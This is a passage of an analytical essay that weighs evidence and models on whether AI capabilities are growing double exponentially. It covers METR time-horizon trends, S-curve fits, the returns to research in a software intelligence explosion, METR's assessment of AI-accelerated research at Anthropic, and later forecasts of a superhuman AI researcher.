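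Orban's criterion would be a problem even with real data. He looks for a positive third derivative, meaning that the acceleration of a quantity is increasing. An ordinary exponential also has a positive third derivative, because every derivative of e^(kt) is positive when k is positive. Orban acknowledges that shrinking doubling times require more than this, but a detector that uses only the third derivative could register a jolt in steady exponential growth.

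### The S-curve and the models that came after it

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) suggests that growth is slowing. It fits an S-curve to METR's 15 record-setting models, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and growth on that curve slows after a turning point on 6 June 2025. The curve fits the data more closely than METR's exponential does, but Ge, Bastani and Bastani warn that the comparison is unfair. They minimised errors in minutes, which gives most of the weight to the newest models, while METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives each doubling equal weight.

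Later models allow a rough check of the simple S-curve, which levels off at twice its height at the turning point. Of the 15 record-setting models, the two released closest to the turning point were OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, with 109 minutes, so the ceiling should be near 200 minutes. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra does not take this estimate literally because its 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even 5.3 hours (318 minutes) is above the ceiling. The larger task set had raised o3's horizon by 29%, but raising the ceiling by as much would bring it only to about 260 minutes, so the simple S-curve was wrong within months.

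This result does not refute Ge and colleagues' broader argument. They treat ability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and reasoning, each with its own S-curve. In their model, progress looks exponential only as long as new technologies take over from those that are levelling off. They put the turning point for reasoning at 6 June 2026. METR found in its November update that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, so there is no sign of the slowdown yet, though another technology could have arrived in time to offset it.

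By early 2026, METR's old 228-task test could no longer have settled whether AI capabilities were growing at a double exponential rate. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the test as nearly saturated. When a model completes almost every task, its estimated time horizon depends on the few it fails, and a small change in those failures can shift the estimate by many hours.

### Work that benchmarks leave out

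A computer can check the answers to most of METR's tasks, which also lets developers train models heavily on such tasks. The November update included work that depends on judgement, and the models did worse at it. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results limit the kinds of work the trend covers, but they are weak evidence about growth rates, since a poor score in one month is compatible with any rate of improvement.

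The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader objection, using figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. He compares the length of real internal tasks that models complete 80% of the time with the length that benchmark trends imply. For the same models, the benchmark estimate is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models of 1 September 2026, he derives a benchmark task length of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, implying internal task lengths of about 12 and 9 minutes.

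Naam extrapolates the benchmark figures in this comparison by converting ECI scores into METR horizons instead of using horizons that METR measured, so any error in the conversion would also affect the ratios. He responds to the objections that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead but has not released comparable data, and that some tasks may have been impossible. The conversion alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. The gap is a strong reason not to assume that a model with a 26-hour horizon can do 26 hours of ordinary office research unaided.

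A gap in level does not determine the growth rate, because a 12-minute horizon can double as often as a 26-hour one. Naam's more relevant finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted. If the slower growth continues, METR's doubling times will overstate the rate of progress on real work, just as its horizons overstate the level. Four months of data from one company is too little to show whether growth on real work is speeding up, slowing down or holding steady.

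## Whether AI that speeds up AI research would produce a double exponential

Harris and Raskin relied on a mechanism, AI that improves AI, which had barely started when they spoke. Past trends therefore can't settle whether they were right about where it leads. The argument from that mechanism to ever faster progress has four premises:

- AI systems do part of the work of AI research.
- Their work raises the pace of AI progress.
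- Better AI systems raise the pace further.
- These gains outweigh the growing difficulty of making discoveries, and any bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments.

Without the last premise, progress could settle at a new steady rate even if AI greatly sped up research. Even together, the four premises imply only that the growth rate keeps rising, which is true of every kind of superexponential growth, not just the double exponential kind.

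### A model of the research feedback loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that AI systems able to do all AI research could set off a "software intelligence explosion", in which they improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. The outcome depends on the returns to research, r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* explains that growth does not accelerate if r is below one, because doubling the effort less than doubles efficiency.

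Let A be the efficiency of AI software and K the cumulative research effort, and assume A = K^r for some constant r. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so the research done each year is proportional to A. In suitable units, dK/dt = A, so the growth rate of A is r × A^(1 − 1/r).

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Pattern | Time to infinity if the first doubling takes six months |
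|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long | slowing growth | never |
| 1 | the same | exponential | never |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | hyperbolic | about 4.6 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | hyperbolic | about 1.7 years |

Real software would reach some finite limit, so the last column shows only how sharply the curve bends. None of these values of r gives a double exponential.

### When the loop does give a double exponential

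Capability grows double exponentially if its growth rate is proportional to its logarithm. Each doubling of capability then adds the same amount to the growth rate, whereas in hyperbolic growth each doubling multiplies the rate by the same factor. If L is the logarithm of capability A and dL/dt = kL, then L grows exponentially and A grows double exponentially. This would happen if, for example, every ten points on a logarithmic scale like the ECI added the same amount to the speed of research. That is possible, but the standard model gives no reason to expect it.

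Exponential growth in an outside input, such as money or human researchers, can also produce a double exponential, but only if discoveries never get harder. With diminishing returns, A grows only exponentially when cumulative effort does, at r times the rate.

The two sources of growth can also combine. If AI does the research while the number of chips, H, grows exponentially, then dK/dt = A × H. When r is one, the growth rate of A is proportional to H, and the result is a double exponential. Kurzweil's model has this form, with spending on computers in place of chips. When r is above one, the curve still reaches infinity at a finite date. When r is below one, A eventually grows exponentially. The research feedback loop that Harris and Raskin described therefore produces a double exponential only if r is exactly one, although a value close to one would produce similar growth for a while.

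Money for chips, the outside input, is growing fast. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026 up to the time of writing. That is 1.7, 2.2 and 3.0 doublings per year, and each rate is about a third higher than the one before, as a double exponential requires. But Todd attributes most of the rise to a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and Anthropic made up a growing share of the total. Unless Anthropic's own growth speeds up, the combined rate will level off at about 3.3 doublings per year, and the double exponential pattern will end.

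### Estimates of r

The best-known estimate of r, from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, has a central value of 1.2, close to the boundary of one, and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If r is spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it is above one is about 58%. Davidson and Houlden put the chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60%, and more than ten years at about 20%. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.

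The choice of data can change the estimate of r substantially. By one measure, the efficiency of image recognition algorithms doubled every 9 months, and by another, which holds the level of performance fixed, it doubled every 16 months. Using the slower figure lowers one estimate of r from 3 to about 1.7. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* concludes that experts disagree mainly because the existing studies rely on flawed data and models. The evidence is too weak to show whether r is above or below one, let alone that it is exactly one.

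### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, dated 5 November 2026, directly tests the earlier steps of the argument. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

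Anthropic could also redact anything that was not public. It told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The withheld material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to estimate r better.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had since March 2024. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow for a time before late 2025, which may make the later rise look larger. METR's overall judgement of about twice the earlier rate also draws on the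 redacted evidence, and its team was not unanimous.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but it is much less certain of its guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view on AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. nostalgebraist sees the same one-time jump in OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores and suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both, since coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's jump. This is a serious alternative explanation for the change in late 2025. It is less convincing for the acceleration by October 2026, but METR's reasons for attributing most of that to AI are redacted.

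The assessment leaves little doubt that AI does part of the research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. AI probably also speeds up progress, at least on tasks with clear answers. Whether better AI speeds it up further is less clear. METR thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025 and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026, so AI's contribution may have grown while the total speed-up stayed about the same. The published estimate is a single average slope for the year after October 2025, so it can't show whether the pace rose during that year.

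### Anthropic's own statements

Anthropic was more definite about the size of the speedup in public than in private. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

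By early November, Anthropic had said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company defines this as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Reasonable analyses put the speedup anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so the public data cannot settle whether the company's rate of progress has doubled.

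The estimates have also risen as the evidence has grown. Mowshowitz reports estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 from two of Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it releases with its models. METR later estimated 1.9. That last increase came from adding unreleased models to the data, so the rising estimates don't show that the growth rate itself rose.

In mid-2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claimed more broadly that AI models are improving at an accelerating rate. It cites the fall in METR's doubling time from seven months to four, and three Claude models, released about a year apart, that could complete tasks of about four minutes, an hour and a half, and twelve hours. The fall in the doubling time is some evidence of one acceleration. But across the three models, task length grew by about 4.5 doublings in the first year and 3 in the second, which suggests a slowdown.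 The twelve-hour figure is too uncertain to show that growth slowed, but the three models do not support the claim that it accelerated.

The essay also reports that a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculated that the figure still implies coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output, if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. He gives this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

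### Whether diminishing returns and bottlenecks stop the loop

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues that people who expect an intelligence explosion have not justified their assumptions about growth. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Transistors per chip kept doubling every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because research effort grew enough to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with AI would not help much, because the problems themselves get harder.

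These examples show that ideas get harder to find, which the r model already allows for, but not that r is below one. An eighteen-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings, and over those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. If cumulative effort grew about as fast as annual effort, r for chips was about five. This estimate does not carry over to AI software, but it shows that a large fall in research productivity is compatible with a strong feedback loop. Thorstad also accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hold back research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. His argument concerns growth over many orders of magnitude, so it leaves room for a few years of acceleration.

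His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI speeds up nine tenths of a process without limit and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. In AI research, the slow part may be experiments, which need chips as well as ideas. Extra AI programmers are of little use once all the chips are busy, although choosing experiments better would get more research out of the same chips.

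Cotra estimates how much research labour would have to speed up for overall progress to double. If training compute and better algorithms contribute equally to the growth of effective compute, and growth in training compute does not speed up, algorithms must improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three. She then assumes that labour and computing power matter equally for finding better algorithms, so labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra puts the speed-up in labour that Anthropic now needs at roughly ten times, with wide uncertainty.

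In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. This seems to support the estimate, but METR treated it as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge such speed-ups accurately.

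If Cotra is right, a tenfold increase in research labour only doubles the pace of progress, and AI's help must keep growing just to maintain that pace. The same assumption makes the feedback loop harder to sustain, because with a fixed number of chips and equal weight on labour and experiments, r must be above two rather than one for growth to accelerate. The threshold moves back towards one if better software also lets each experiment use less compute.

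Naam (2026) makes the strongest recent case that the loop is too weak, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that progress shows no sign of runaway acceleration. He adds that he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

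METR's report, published five weeks after Naam wrote in September, weakens his point about acceleration, at least for Anthropic's benchmark scores. It does not refute his estimate of the loop's strength, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still raise the growth rate once, and METR's public data are consistent with a single rise. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is the most direct answer to Thorstad and Naam, and it comes from people who saw internal data. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, and a year without obvious bottlenecks falls far short of the sustained growth that Thorstad doubts.

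### Forecasts from one doubling

METR measured the rise in Anthropic's benchmark scores, but AI's share of the speed-up is METR's judgement, and the tenfold speed-up in labour comes from Cotra's simple model. The later forecasts are extrapolations from these figures. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That conclusion assumes that better AI will keep raising the pace, and this assumption has the least direct evidence of any part of the argument.

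The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term roughly means AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the best human researchers. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive forecaster in the group had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

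| What they extrapolate | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of their speed-up, exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Their full model, using only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November 2026 | February 2027 |

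Of the four methods in this table, only the full model includes the effect of further automation on the pace of research, and it gives the earliest date. The other three leave that effect out and still give dates in 2027 or 2028. A forecast of very capable AI within two years therefore does not depend on the feedback loop getting stronger, let alone on a double exponential.

The full model's date deserves less weight than the model's detail suggests. Before METR's report, even the group's most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of at least a 1.7-times speed-up by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues kept the model and selected the runs that matched the new figure, but they could not establish why the model had been wrong. The model also gives a later date if they assume that AI had sped up progress by 1.2 times in May. METR's report influenced the revision more than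 any other single factor, so the new forecast does not independently support METR's findings.
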